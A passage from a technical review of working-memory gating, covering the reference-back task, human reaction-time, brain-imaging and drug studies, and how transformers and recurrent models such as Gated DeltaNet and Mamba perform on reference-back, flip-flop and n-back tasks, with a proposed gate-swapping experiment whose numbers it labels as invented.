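| 4 | red O | different | opens | O replaces X |
| 5 | red O | same | stays open | O |
| 6 | red X | different | stays open | X replaces O |
| 7 | blue X | same | closes | X |
| 8 | blue X | same | stays closed | X |

The decision and the two buttons are the same for both colours, so researchers can compare trials that differ mainly in what the person must do with their memory.

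### Four subtractions

| Operation | Average response times to subtract | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | red after blue, minus red after red | 4, minus 5 and 6 |
| Closing | blue after red, minus blue after blue | 2 and 7, minus 3 and 8 |
| Updating | red after red, minus blue after blue | 5 and 6, minus 3 and 8 |
| Substitution | the gap between "different" and "same" for red after red, minus the same gap for blue after blue | (6 minus 5), minus (3 minus 8) |

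On trial 4, the person has to open the gate, which was closed for trial 3, but on trials 5 and 6 it is already open. All three trials require a decision about a letter in a red frame, so any extra time on trial 4 should be the time it takes to open the gate. The time it takes to close the gate is estimated in the same way from trials with blue frames. The updating contrast uses only trials on which the frame stays the same colour, and compares those where memory is ready for new content with those where it is shielded from it.

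Updating includes trials like 5, where the new reference is the letter that the person already had in mind. Substitution measures the extra time needed to replace one letter with another. It needs a double subtraction because people answer "different" more slowly than "same" even when they have nothing to store. *Decomposing working memory subprocesses with the reference-back paradigm* (Gaál, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) reports average response times for 24 young adults. On trials where the frame colour repeated, they took 477 ms with a red frame and 451 ms with a blue one if the letter matched the reference, and 592 ms and 511 ms if it differed. A red frame therefore added 26 ms for a matching letter and 81 ms for a different one, and the difference between these, 55 ms, is the measure of substitution.

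All four subtractions rely on the assumption that an extra operation adds its own time and changes nothing else. The assumption fails if two operations overlap or if something speeds up the baseline trials.

Researchers could apply the same subtractions to a recurrent network's gate values or the size of its writes. Response times would not be useful for a network that does the same amount of computation for every token. Under the delta rule, a network that has stored O as the reference should write almost nothing on trial 5, however far its write gate opens.

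### How long each operation seems to take

The table compares Gaál and colleagues' results, which combine younger and older adults, with three other studies. Jongkees (2020), in *Baseline-dependent effect of dopamine's precursor L-tyrosine on working memory gating*, tested young adults on L-tyrosine and on a placebo, and the table shows the placebo results. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* reports response times measured in an MRI scanner. Limburg, Beste and Prochnow (2026), in *Working memory gating across sensory modalities reveals modality-specific maintenance mechanisms*, used the ordinary visual task and two versions with sound, and the table shows only the results for the visual task.

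| Cost in ms | Updating | Substitution | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaál and colleagues | 47 | 89 | 36 | 78 |
| Jongkees | 91 | – | 65 | 84 |
| 7T study | 35 | 125 | 60 | 8 |
| Limburg and colleagues | – | – | 26 | 138 |

The 8 ms delay for closing the gate in the 7T study was the only one too small to count. Closing delays vary most and are often longer than opening delays. This doesn't fit well with PBWM, in which the gate is closed by default, so closing it should be easier than opening it.

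Kessler and Verschooren noticed that the difference between closing and opening times depended on the pause between trials. In three earlier experiments with pauses of 1.8 seconds or less, closing took 50 to 83 ms longer than opening. In three with mostly longer pauses, the two took about the same time. When they varied the pause themselves, closing took longer than opening after a one-second pause but not after a four-second one.

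The difference came mostly from trials like 3, which repeats trial 2 exactly. Both show a blue O, and the answer to both is "different". Kessler and Verschooren argue that a person who compares the O with the reference briefly holds both letters in memory, then needs up to a second to remove the O. If another blue O appears before they have removed the first, they can respond unusually fast. Trial 3 is part of the baseline for closing, so a fast response there makes closing look slow. In their second experiment, when people answered "different" twice in a row with a short pause, closing added 412 ms to response times and opening added 124 ms. With a long pause, closing added 156 ms and opening added 86 ms.

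They found this pattern by exploring the data from their first experiment, but it appeared again in the second, with 39 new participants. It doesn't explain the result from Jongkees, who used a one-second pause and found no reliable difference between the opening and closing costs.

The accuracy results also differ from the response times. Across Limburg and colleagues' three versions, switching to a reference trial lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, while switching to a comparison trial raised it by 1.0. In the 7T study, the same switches lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and raised it by 2.9, respectively. People may therefore be slower but more accurate when closing the gate than when opening it. A default-closed gate fits the errors better than it fits the response times.

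The delay from closing the gate also depends on how people receive the instruction. It rose from 138 to 179 ms when Limburg and colleagues replaced the coloured frames with high and low tones, and was 106 ms with coloured frames and spoken letters. The delay from opening the gate stayed between 26 and 36 ms. The closing delay therefore seems to include some of the time people take to interpret the cue, as well as any time taken by the gate itself.

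### Looking for the gate in the basal ganglia

Nir-Cohen and colleagues were the first to scan people doing the reference-back task, using a 3-tesla scanner and showing faces instead of letters. They found activity in the striatum for opening and substitution but not for closing, much as PBWM predicts. The 7T study repeated the test with usable data from 35 participants, a stronger magnet and scan settings chosen for small structures deep in the brain. It also covered two midbrain areas that contain dopamine neurons, the ventral tegmental area and the compact part of the substantia nigra.

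They report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely under the hypothesis that the area responds as under the hypothesis that it does not, and 0.2 means the reverse. Values between about 1/3 and 3 are weak evidence either way.

| Contrast | Striatum, left and right | Right ventral tegmental area | Right substantia nigra, compact part |
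|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Closing | 0.64 and 1.24 | 0.40 | 32.3 |
| Substitution | 3.85 and 3.29 | 4.09 | 13.3 |
| Updating | 1.94 and 2.23 | 2.19 | 142.5 |

Substitution activated the striatum, the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex, broadly as PBWM predicts. The results were evidence against any response to opening in the striatum, which contradicts the earlier scan. The thalamus responded to opening in a map of the whole brain, but not clearly when the researchers averaged activity over the entire thalamus.

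The opening result is only limited evidence against PBWM, because the contrast doesn't measure opening as the model defines it. In PBWM, a gate opens briefly and closes again, so it would have to open on trials 5 and 6 as well as trial 4. Subtracting trials 5 and 6 could therefore cancel the activity related to opening. Half of the trials that count as opening also repeat the stored letter, so nothing in memory needs to change. In *Understanding subprocesses of working memory through the lens of model-based cognitive neuroscience* (2020), Trutti, Verschooren and colleagues had already argued that the default-closed gate is probably too strong an assumption, since it implies that every update requires an opening and doesn't explain why opening and updating slow responses separately.

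But if the contrast can't test the gate in PBWM, the striatal activity that Nir-Cohen and colleagues found for opening isn't evidence for the model either. The updating contrast is arguably a better test, because it compares trials that need a gate signal with trials that don't. In that contrast, the evidence for the striatum was weak, but it was strong for two other parts of the basal ganglia, the left external pallidum (Bayes factor 90) and the right subthalamic nucleus (Bayes factor 14).

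The evidence for substitution is also modest, with Bayes factors of only 3 or 4 in a study that tested 14 areas in four contrasts, and the participants did fewer trials than in earlier studies. The midbrain results are more striking but harder to interpret, because a scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine. PBWM uses dopamine bursts mainly to train the gates, so it doesn't require one each time a practised person replaces a letter. The results don't support models in which a burst opens the gate directly either, because the midbrain areas showed no response to opening.

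### What electrical recordings add

Scans are too slow to show the order of events within a trial, so Gaál and colleagues recorded event-related potentials, which are average changes in voltage at the scalp after a stimulus. They applied the same four subtractions to these recordings. The effects of opening and closing began about 150 ms after the letter appeared. In young adults, the effect of substitution began at about 250 ms, over the front of the head. This fits the idea that the gate changes state before new content replaces old, but the contrasts use different trials, so they don't show that one event follows the other within a single trial.

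The updating contrast showed a difference over the visual areas after only 80 ms. This may have little to do with memory, because the contrast compares red frames with blue ones, and the visual system responds differently to different colours. Swapping the meaning of the colours for half of the participants would help to rule out an effect of colour.

Brain recordings can also reveal differences that don't appear in response times. Opening the gate slowed older and younger adults by similar amounts, but their brain responses during opening differed. Substitution slowed older adults much more, by 123 ms compared with 55 ms in younger adults, and their brain response to it came later and further back on the head.

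Other electrical markers have been less dependable. The P3b, a positive wave that peaks around 300 ms after a stimulus, was long a candidate marker of memory updating. According to Trutti and colleagues, Rac-Lubashevsky and Kessler found that it depended on whether the letter matched the reference, which suggests that it reflects the comparison rather than updating. Rac-Lubashevsky and Kessler had also linked closing to an increase in theta rhythm, a common sign of cognitive control. Limburg and colleagues found no change in theta during closing in two versions of the task and a decrease in the third. In all three versions, the alpha and beta rhythms weakened during closing, but the brain areas involved differed between versions. Limburg and colleagues conclude that closing depends partly on which senses the task uses.

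### A drug test of the dopamine account

If dopamine affects the gate, changing the supply of dopamine should change how long some gate operations take but not others. Jongkees gave volunteers two grams of L-tyrosine, which the body uses to make dopamine, in one session and a placebo in another. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenter knew which session used L-tyrosine. In the 39 people whose data Jongkees analysed, the average times hardly differed between sessions. Opening, for example, took 64 ms with L-tyrosine and 65 ms with the placebo.

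With L-tyrosine, opening costs varied less across people, and their standard deviation fell from 109 to 78 ms. For closing costs it fell only from 65 to 58 ms, a difference that could easily be chance, and for updating costs it rose slightly. Jongkees suggests that L-tyrosine helped people who opened the gate slowly and hindered those who opened it quickly, because too much dopamine can be as harmful as too little. The whole group would not become less varied just because people with extreme scores in one session tend to score closer to average in the next, even without a drug, and Jongkees had balanced the order of the sessions.

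This is the most specific link between dopamine and opening the gate in these studies, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.023 in a one-sided test, and Jongkees ran the same test on all three costs. Correcting for three tests would raise the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also did not measure dopamine, so it can't show where in the brain L-tyrosine acted.

### Two memories instead of one

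The original task has only one reference, so it can't show whether people update one item while protecting another, or how they choose between stored items. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank added a second category. A person might hold the letter O and the symbol %. If a red X appears, they have to compare it with the O, ignore the %, and then replace only the O. The task varies three things independently:

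- **Input gating** changes when the task switches between storing and only comparing.
- **Output gating** changes when the relevant category switches between letters and symbols.
- **Response gating** changes when the answer switches between "same" and "different".

In 30 participants, each kind of switch slowed responses. Two switches together slowed responses by less than the sum of their separate delays, which suggests that the operations overlap in time. In electrical recordings, the signals related to input, output and response switches also overlapped, all three between about 410 and 470 ms. They appeared in that order, and the response signal lasted longest. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank had predicted this pattern from hierarchical versions of PBWM, in which the gates work partly in parallel but a response has to wait until conflicts higher in the hierarchy are resolved.

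They also asked why switching slows people down, using a drift diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, and then gives the corresponding answer. The drift rate $v$ is how fast useful evidence comes in, and the threshold $a$ is the distance between the boundaries. If the person starts halfway between them and the noise has a standard size of 1, then:

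$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-av}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\left(\frac{av}{2}\right)$$

Some invented values show why it helps to look at speed and accuracy together:

| | $a$ | $v$ | Accuracy | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5 | 2.0 | 95.3% | 339 ms |
| More cautious | 2.0 | 2.0 | 98.2% | 482 ms |
| Poorer evidence | 1.5 | 1.5 | 90.5% | 405 ms |

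A higher threshold, which reflects more caution, and a lower drift rate, which reflects poorer evidence, both slow responses, but the first makes them more accurate and the second less. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank found that switching any of the three gates raised the threshold. Their theory predicts this, because conflict between old and new content should activate the subthalamic nucleus, which holds back all responses until the conflict is resolved. Drift rates were also lower when people had to store something, so caution explains only part of the slowing.

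The experiment supports PBWM's account of how the operations fit together in time, but not its anatomical claims. As Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank point out, scalp recordings can't show whether the basal ganglia were involved. The threshold would also rise if people simply became more careful whenever the instructions changed.

### Other ways to isolate gating

The AX-CPT is roughly the 1-2-AX task without the digits. People respond to an X as a target only if an A came before it. The first letter requires no decision, so the task tests whether people store a context cue for later use. Usually, most trials are A followed by X. People who have stored the A therefore expect an X and tend to make errors when a Y appears. If they fail to store a B, they tend to treat the next X as a target. These errors show whether people stored the context, but not how much opening, updating or closing the gate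 contributed.

In distractor-filtering tasks, relevant and irrelevant items appear together. McNab and Klingberg (2008) told people before each display whether they would have to ignore some of its items. Activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia rose before the display appeared, and this activity, especially in the globus pallidus, predicted how well people kept irrelevant items out of memory. The design isolates preparation for filtering, but it may involve a different kind of gate. In *The Role of Working Memory Gating in Task Switching*, Kessler (2017) distinguishes between protecting a memory from items that arrive later and selecting among items that appear together, which is closer to ordinary attention.

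Dopamine seems to matter for filtering too. *Dopamine Alters the Fidelity of Working Memory Representations according to Attentional Demands* reports that cabergoline, a drug that activates one type of dopamine receptor, improved memory for a single item when there were no distractors and worsened it when there were. The drug could have this effect by making it easier for everything, including distractors, to enter memory.

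Bhandari and Badre (2018) tested whether people carry a gating policy from one task to another. As in Chatham and colleagues' task, the cue that showed which items mattered came either first, which allowed input gating, or last, which required output gating. After practising with one order, people tended to keep the old policy in a new task, even where another would have worked better. The policy they had learned was therefore partly independent of the items and rules they had practised with.

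### Is it only task switching?

When the frame changes from blue to red, the instructions change too, and people slow down whenever they switch tasks. The slowing attributed to opening and closing the gate might come entirely from task switching.

Kessler tested this with a version of the task in which people had to remember which judgement to make, rather than a letter. They saw a digit, with a cue beside it, and judged either whether the digit was odd or even or whether it was larger than 5. If the frame was red, they had to make the judgement the cue indicated, but if it was blue, they had to ignore the cue and carry on with the previous judgement. Going from blue to red therefore meant opening the gate to a new cue, which might or might not call for a different judgement.

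In two experiments, with 18 and 28 participants in the analysis, opening the gate clearly slowed responses when the judgement stayed the same, but not when it changed. Kessler argues that if a change of frame were just another task switch, the two delays would add up or make each other worse. Since they did not, Kessler concludes that opening must be a separate process that can run at the same time as the switch.

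This argument is weaker than it seems. The same result could also arise if people made one general adjustment whenever anything about the task changed, and it slowed them only once however many things changed. Or people might be especially fast when the frame and the judgement both repeat, and lose that advantage when either changes. Kessler and Verschooren's later finding about trial 3 shows that such repetition effects can be large. Kessler also acknowledges that opening the gate may be one part of switching tasks, in which case the longer switch cost already includes it.

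This objection applies less to substitution, because that contrast uses only trials on which the frame colour repeats and compares letters within each colour before comparing the colours. In the 7T study, activity in the striatum was clearest for substitution. Opening mainly involved activity in frontal and parietal areas associated with attention, and the researchers suggest that the opening cost may reflect a shift of attention.

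Kessler and Verschooren keep the gate but give attention a larger role. In their account, paying attention to a letter is enough to bring it into memory, so the blue O on trial 2 gets in even though the gate is closed. The closed gate stops the O from replacing the X as the reference. They infer this from response times and did not measure what was in memory at that moment. But if they are right, finding the O in someone's memory would not mean that the gate had failed. The same would apply to a recurrent layer that stored the O under a different key from the reference.

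## What artificial networks do on working memory tasks

Reference-back needs only a symbol and an instruction on each trial, so it is easy to turn into text for a language model. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory*, Traylor, Merullo, Frank and Pavlick converted the two-category version to text and trained small transformers on it. They wanted to know whether a transformer would learn something like gating even though it doesn't need to limit what it keeps in memory.

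### Reference-back as text

On each trial, the model reads an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), the name of one of two registers, and a symbol. It has to predict whether the symbol matches the one in that register. If the instruction was "store", the new symbol then replaces the one in the register.

| Trial | Correct answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| store, register 0, A | none needed | A | empty |
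| store, register 1, B | none needed | A | B |
| store, register 0, C | different | C | B |
| ignore, register 1, C | different | C | B |
| ignore, register 0, A | different | C | B |

On the fourth trial, the model has to look in the right register, and on the fifth it has to account for C having replaced A. A model can do fairly well without either skill. Always answering "different" is right about two thirds of the time, and answering "same" whenever an earlier trial stored that symbol in that register is right 80% of the time.

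The transformer had two attention layers with two heads each, and none of the other parts of a standard transformer. It trained for 60 passes over 100,000 sequences of ten trials each. After a small search over settings, Traylor and colleagues picked a model that got every answer right on new sequences and studied how it did so.

The first layer gathers each trial's instruction, register and symbol at the symbol's position. The second layer then looks up the relevant trial. On average, 86.8% of its attention went to "store" trials and 0.4% to "ignore" trials. When the model was choosing an answer, 92.5% went to trials with the right register and 3.3% to trials with the other register.

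To find the cause, they used patching, which means copying small parts of the model's activity from one run into another. They changed "store" to "ignore" in the trial that had last set the register, ran the model on the changed sequence, and copied only that trial's second-layer keys into a run on the original sequence. Attention moved away from the trial every time, even though the rest of the activity still came from the original sequence. Changing the register in the keys had the same effect. Changing the register in the query made the model look up the other register and give the answer that fitted its content. No change to the query made the model attend to an ignored trial.

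Traylor and colleagues conclude that the keys act as input gates and the queries as output gates. The match with output gating seems good, but the keys are an odd kind of input gate because an ignored symbol still has an entry in the attention layer, and its key only makes that entry hard to retrieve. This is closer to Kessler and Verschooren's account, in which an ignored letter enters memory without becoming the reference, than to PBWM's closed stripe.

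### High scores without the gating solution

They then trained 20 more models that differed only in their random starting point. Five got every answer right, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. They ran two patching tests on all 20, one that closed an input gate through the keys and one that switched registers through the query. Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both tests less than halfway through training. Many of the others failed, some with scores as low as 49%, although their accuracy on the task was far above the 80% that the shortcut allows.

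A model can therefore score very well on a gating task without gating the way the first model did. But failing a patching test doesn't prove that a model has no gate. The input test changes only one trial's keys in one layer, so it would miss a gate in a model that marked ignored trials in its values or kept a usable copy of the trial at another position.

In many models, the loss dropped suddenly as the patching scores rose. Traylor and colleagues take this as the moment when the model learns the gating policy. They did not test any of the models with more registers or new symbols, so it is unclear how general the policy is.

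### Why a recurrent model could work differently

The transformer never has to discard anything. Ignored symbols do not interfere with the reference, and to replace a reference the model only has to find the latest matching entry. If a recurrent layer writes an ignored symbol to memory, that symbol can disturb the stored reference. The layer also has to erase the old reference when it stores a new one, or the two will mix. The delta rule suits this task well if the model uses the register's name as the key, but training may not produce that solution.

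Two architectures can also reach similar accuracy in different ways. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) used interventions to compare how networks recall key-value pairs. Transformers stored the associations as they read the sequence. Mamba did something similar, but through its short convolution rather than its recurrent state. According to *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), later work questioned this finding after tuning the learning rates. Still, the finding suggests that researchers may attribute to a gate in a Mamba-like layer what the convolution does.

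The closest test on a recurrent model is the flip-flop task, from *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023). It resembles reference-back with one register and two symbols. The instructions are "write", "ignore" and "read", and after "read" the model must produce the last bit written. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained tiny Mamba-2 models on this task. A one-layer model got every training-length sequence right, and 96% of sequences up to twice as long. With two layers, accuracy on the longer sequences was 99%.

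Zhou then added an "undo" instruction, which cancels the last write and restores the bit before it. The two-layer model still got 98.55% of ordinary sequences right, but undo instructions were rare in those sequences. When Zhou tested the model on eleven writes followed by ten undos, it got only 41% right. In 38% of the sequences the model had answered correctly, a further test found signs that it was flipping the current bit instead of retrieving an earlier one. Flipping can't fully explain the 41%, because ten flips return a bit to its starting value, so a model that only flipped would be right half the time if the bits were independent.

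Zhou concludes that the model had stored the earlier bits but failed to retrieve them. This conclusion rests on an ablation on sequences that the model got right, so it is weaker evidence about the failures. Still, the models handled store and ignore easily, which makes the full reference-back task a reasonable next step.

### N-back and the risk of testing the wrong task

Researchers have studied language models much more with the n-back task. A person or model sees a stream of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter $N$ positions earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of K, B, F, B is a match, but the last letter of B, K, F, B is not, because the earlier B is three positions back. Such near misses are called lures. Calling a lure a match suggests that the person or model remembered the letter but either did not remember its position or did not use it to answer.

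N-back does not isolate gating well, because every letter has to enter memory and every answer involves storing, updating, matching and removing letters. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank preferred reference-back for this reason. The advantage of n-back here is that the results cover many models.

A model may also be doing a different task from the one it was given. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the letter they were comparing with, which showed what rule they were following. Qwen 1.5 14B was perfect on 1-back but named the right letter only 9% of the time on 2-back. It compared each letter with the previous one throughout, despite instructions and a worked example. A psychologist who saw a person do this would assume the person had misunderstood the task.

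Gemma 2 27B started by following the 2-back rule, but by about halfway through the 24 letters it was giving 1-back answers more often than 2-back answers. When Hu and Lewis put more 1-back answers into its history, it gave more of them afterwards. Llama 3.1 70B kept to the 2-back rule and named the right letter 99% of the time.

On 10-back, Llama named the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% if it first saw examples of every easier version. Its same-or-different judgements were right 72% of the time without those examples and 85% with them. The score without them is only five points above the 67% it would get by always answering "different", since 8 of the 24 letters were matches.

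In another version, models recited the most recent letters before each answer, and even the weakest improved a lot. A test of a recurrent state has to prevent this recitation, because a model that writes down what it remembers can read it back and store it again.

### Finding an item and misreading it

Attention keeps every letter available, so it isn't obvious why a transformer should find n-back hard. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a two-layer transformer could learn such tasks perfectly, while pretrained models, like people, got worse with more to remember. They attribute this to interference, in which the model's representations of several letters overlap and the wrong ones affect the answer. Attention may also be imprecise, landing partly on the letters next to the right one.

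Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested these explanations against each other in 15 pretrained transformers from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompts contained the correct answers to earlier letters, which kept errors from building up. In 76 of 90 cases, $N$-back was the rule that best fit the model's answers.

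Gong measured performance with $d'$, the distance between a model's typical responses to matches and non-matches, in units of their spread. With an unbiased threshold and normally distributed responses:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d'/2)$$

The median $d'$ fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.52 on 6-back, equivalent to accuracy falling from about 90% to 60%. On 2-back, models wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures at neighbouring positions, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

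Gong then identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task. When models missed a true match on 2-back, these heads failed to attend to the right letter only 16% of the time. In the remaining cases they attended to it, but either their output already favored the wrong answer or later layers lost the right one.

These figures are medians, and they don't describe the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose examined heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses in 2-back and 51% in 3-back. Gong notes that individual heads matter less in larger models, so heads that weren't examined may have found the letter. The claim that models find the right letter is therefore less secure for larger models than for smaller ones.

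When a model mistook a lure for a match, its heads had usually attended to the lure, because they search for the same letter. Rejecting a lure also requires information that the letter is in the wrong position. Gong trained probes to tell matches from lures using the model's internal activity. On 2-back, the probes did so almost perfectly, and they correctly classified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. The model's activity therefore contained the information needed to reject most of these lures, but the model made little use of it.

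The interventions compared two possible remedies:

| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter information in every item except the right one | +0.60 |
| Halve a random part of the same size instead | −0.03 |

In Qwen2.5-14B, the second change raised $d'$ on 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, or from about 79% to 95% correct. False alarms fell in most models, while the rate of correctly detected matches hardly changed.

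This is good evidence that competing letters do harm, but the comparison with sharpening is uneven. The intervention requires information about which item is correct in order to leave it unchanged, whereas sharpening doesn't use that information. The intervention therefore also helps the model choose, since a blurred lure attracts less attention. Gong treats it as a causal test rather than a practical fix. The probes provide separate evidence that the needed information was available without any hint.

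### N-back in recurrent networks

Gong also trained several recurrent networks from scratch. An LSTM with 512 numbers in its state solved n-back at every $N$, as did a linear recurrent unit, a simpler network whose decay is the same for every token. But the $d'$ of a selective state space model, the type of network that includes Mamba, fell from 8.2 to 2.9 as $N$ grew, even with 512 numbers in its state. A $d'$ of 2.9 is still about 93% correct, far better than the pretrained transformers, although Gong trained this model only on n-back.

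So input-dependent gates didn't help here, and may have hurt performance. In n-back, every letter has to be stored, and the correct response depends on how long ago it appeared. With a fixed decay, the strength of a memory can indicate its age, but it does so less reliably when the decay changes with each letter. This explanation is a guess, because Gong did not probe the recurrent networks or intervene on them. The networks may have lost the letters, or kept them and misread them as the transformers did.

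### Which gates help a model ignore distractors

Other tasks require a model to keep some items and drop the rest, which should favor selective gates. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tasks, SelectivBench, in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*. A simple grammar generates strings of symbols, and each symbol can have several hidden meanings, as "bank" can mean a riverside or a business. The model has to infer the current meaning from what came before.

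They then added distractors. In one version, ten tokens of random noise separate the symbols. These are easy to recognise, so a gate that receives only the current token could block them. In a harder version, the distractors are ordinary symbols that the grammar doesn't allow at that point. The same symbol can be important in one place and a distractor in another, so the model needs context to reject it. Such a distractor followed 10% of the symbols in training and every symbol in the test.

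The table shows accuracy for the largest models, which mostly have 80 to 90 million parameters. Gated linear attention decays each key channel separately and adds new content without correcting the old.

| Model | Numbers in state | No distractors | Noise | Misplaced symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 105,000 | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Gated linear attention | 52,000 | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Mamba | 166,000 | 89% | 71% | 63% |
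| Mamba-2 | 332,000 | 92% | 67% | 64% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 210,000 | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Transformer | grows with text | 86% | 77% | 67% |

Bouhadjar and colleagues credit three features. The first is fast forgetting, which DeltaNet lacks because it can only erase along the current key. The evidence for this is strong. DeltaNet did worst in every column although its state was twice as large as that of gated linear attention, and Gated DeltaNet, which adds decay to DeltaNet, did much better. Similarly, *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) reports that DeltaNet could find a hidden item almost perfectly among repetitive filler but did much worse among real essays, where there was more to erase. But decay can also erase needed information. Mamba-2 lost the item in the repetitive text once the text was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

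They also credit the link between forgetting and writing in Mamba, where a gate that writes more also forgets more. Gated linear attention sets the two independently and did poorly with misplaced symbols. But it also had the smallest state, while Mamba-2, the best of the recurrent models, had the largest. Since the models differ in several ways, the comparison can't show that the link itself helps.

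The third feature is the delta rule's correction along the key, which seemed to help with noise, especially when Bouhadjar and colleagues lengthened the gaps to as many as 100 tokens. At those lengths, Gated DeltaNet and a more elaborate related model performed best, while the transformer's accuracy fell close to chance. But Gated DeltaNet did worse than Mamba-2 when symbols were misplaced. A model that filters out obvious noise well may therefore be worse at deciding from context what to ignore, which reference-back requires.

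### A proposed reference-back test for Gated DeltaNet

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run reference-back on a selective recurrent model and recorded its gates. Zhou's flip-flop tests are similar but do not examine the gates. *DeltaTrace* (2026) traces a token's influence on the output back through both gates of Gated DeltaNet, but does not use a gating task. All numbers in the proposal below are invented.

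The simplest version would train a small model with two Gated DeltaNet layers and no attention. Each trial would have an instruction, a register, a symbol and a full stop. The model would predict "same" or "different" after the symbol, but the next input would be the full stop, not the answer. In Traylor and colleagues' version, earlier answers were available in later trials. If the input is "ignore, register 0, C, same", the answer shows that register 0 contains C, so a model that had nearly lost the C could store it again.

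The full stop also gives the model a chance to store the symbol after comparing it. Gated DeltaNet updates its state before reading from it. If a layer wrote the new symbol at full strength under the register's key and queried that key at the same token, it would get back the new symbol instead of the old reference. To compare the two, it would need to read the old reference earlier or store the new symbol later. The write may therefore not happen where the symbol appears, so researchers should record all four tokens of each trial.

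The central comparison uses two sequences that differ in one instruction. They are shown here for a single register:

| Trial | "Store" sequence | "Ignore" sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | store X | store X |
| 2 | store O | ignore O |
| 3, if the symbol is O | same | different |
| 3, if the symbol is X | different | same |
| 3, if the symbol is Z | different | different |

Trial 2 has the same answer in both sequences, so the answer cannot explain any difference in the gates. Trial 3 also reveals shortcuts. A model that always compares the current symbol with the previous one will fail when O follows "ignore O", and a model that accepts any symbol it has ever stored will fail when X follows "store O".

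For each head and token, the researchers would record the decay $\alpha_t$, the write gate $\beta_t$, and the size of the correction that the layer adds to its decayed state:

$$\beta_t\,\lVert v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t\rVert$$

They would also measure how much of an ignored symbol gets in. Subtracting the "ignore" state from the "store" state is not enough, because the two instructions are different words and leave traces of their own. It is better to change the symbol and keep the instruction. If $S_{\text{ignore},O}$ is the state after "ignore O", and the other terms follow the same pattern, the leak is:

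$$L = \frac{\lVert S_{\text{ignore},O} - S_{\text{ignore},Z}\rVert}{\lVert S_{\text{store},O} - S_{\text{store},Z}\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that ignored symbols leave no trace, and 1 means that they leave as much as stored ones. The ratio is only useful for heads that store something, because the denominator is close to zero for the others. A high leak is not necessarily a failure, because the ignored symbol may be written under a different key from the reference.

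With two registers, a model that used the decay to clear register 0 would also weaken register 1. If the model has learned selective updating, $\alpha_t$ should therefore stay high on "store" trials, and $\beta_t$ should account for most of the clearing.

### Swapping the gates

A write gate that is high for "store" and low for "ignore" may still not be what protects the reference. Researchers could test this by running both sequences, then copying the write gates for trial 2 from the "store" run into the "ignore" run while keeping the "ignore" run's keys, values and decay. If the gate determines what the model stores, the model should treat O as the reference.

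The layer could ignore a symbol in at least two other ways. It could write the symbol under an unrelated key, or write the old reference again in place of the new symbol. Suppose the value for X is 1 and the value for O is −1, the state starts with X at full strength, and nothing decays. In the "store" run, the layer writes O under the register's key with a gate of 0.95. The table shows what the "ignore" run returns for the register's key after a swap.

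| How the model ignores O | No swap | Swap gate | Swap key | Swap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate of 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated key | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 1.00 |
| Writes X again | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.90 |

Each method has one swap that turns X into O. A real model could combine methods, for example by lowering the gate and also changing the key, and researchers would then need to swap both together. Several heads may also hold the reference, so a swap in one head could fail even if every head relied on its gate.

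$\beta_t$ controls erasing as well as writing, so after a swap the model may stop recognising X either because it has lost X or because it has gained O. Testing it with X, O and Z separates these cases. If the model answers "different" to all three, the swap erased the old reference without installing a new one. A control swap between two "ignore" runs should leave the answers unchanged.

A published experiment on pretrained hybrids shows that editing write gates can change behaviour. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models rely more on a supplied text and less on a user's unsupported claims. They had the model pick out the relevant tokens, then adjusted its attention and write gates at those tokens. In one comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, they varied only how far they opened the write gates for the supplied text. When the text contradicted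 the model's usual answer, the model followed the text 59.3% of the time with the gates unchanged and 67.6% with them fully open.

That is a difference of about 15 questions out of 182. When the user also made a false claim, the effect was smaller and less regular, at 59.9% and 62.6%, with 58.2% for gates opened halfway. Opening a gate for a whole passage is much cruder than swapping it for one symbol. The experiment shows that the proposed intervention is feasible in a large model, but not that these models use their gates to follow instructions about what to store.

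### When a gate could show a switching cost

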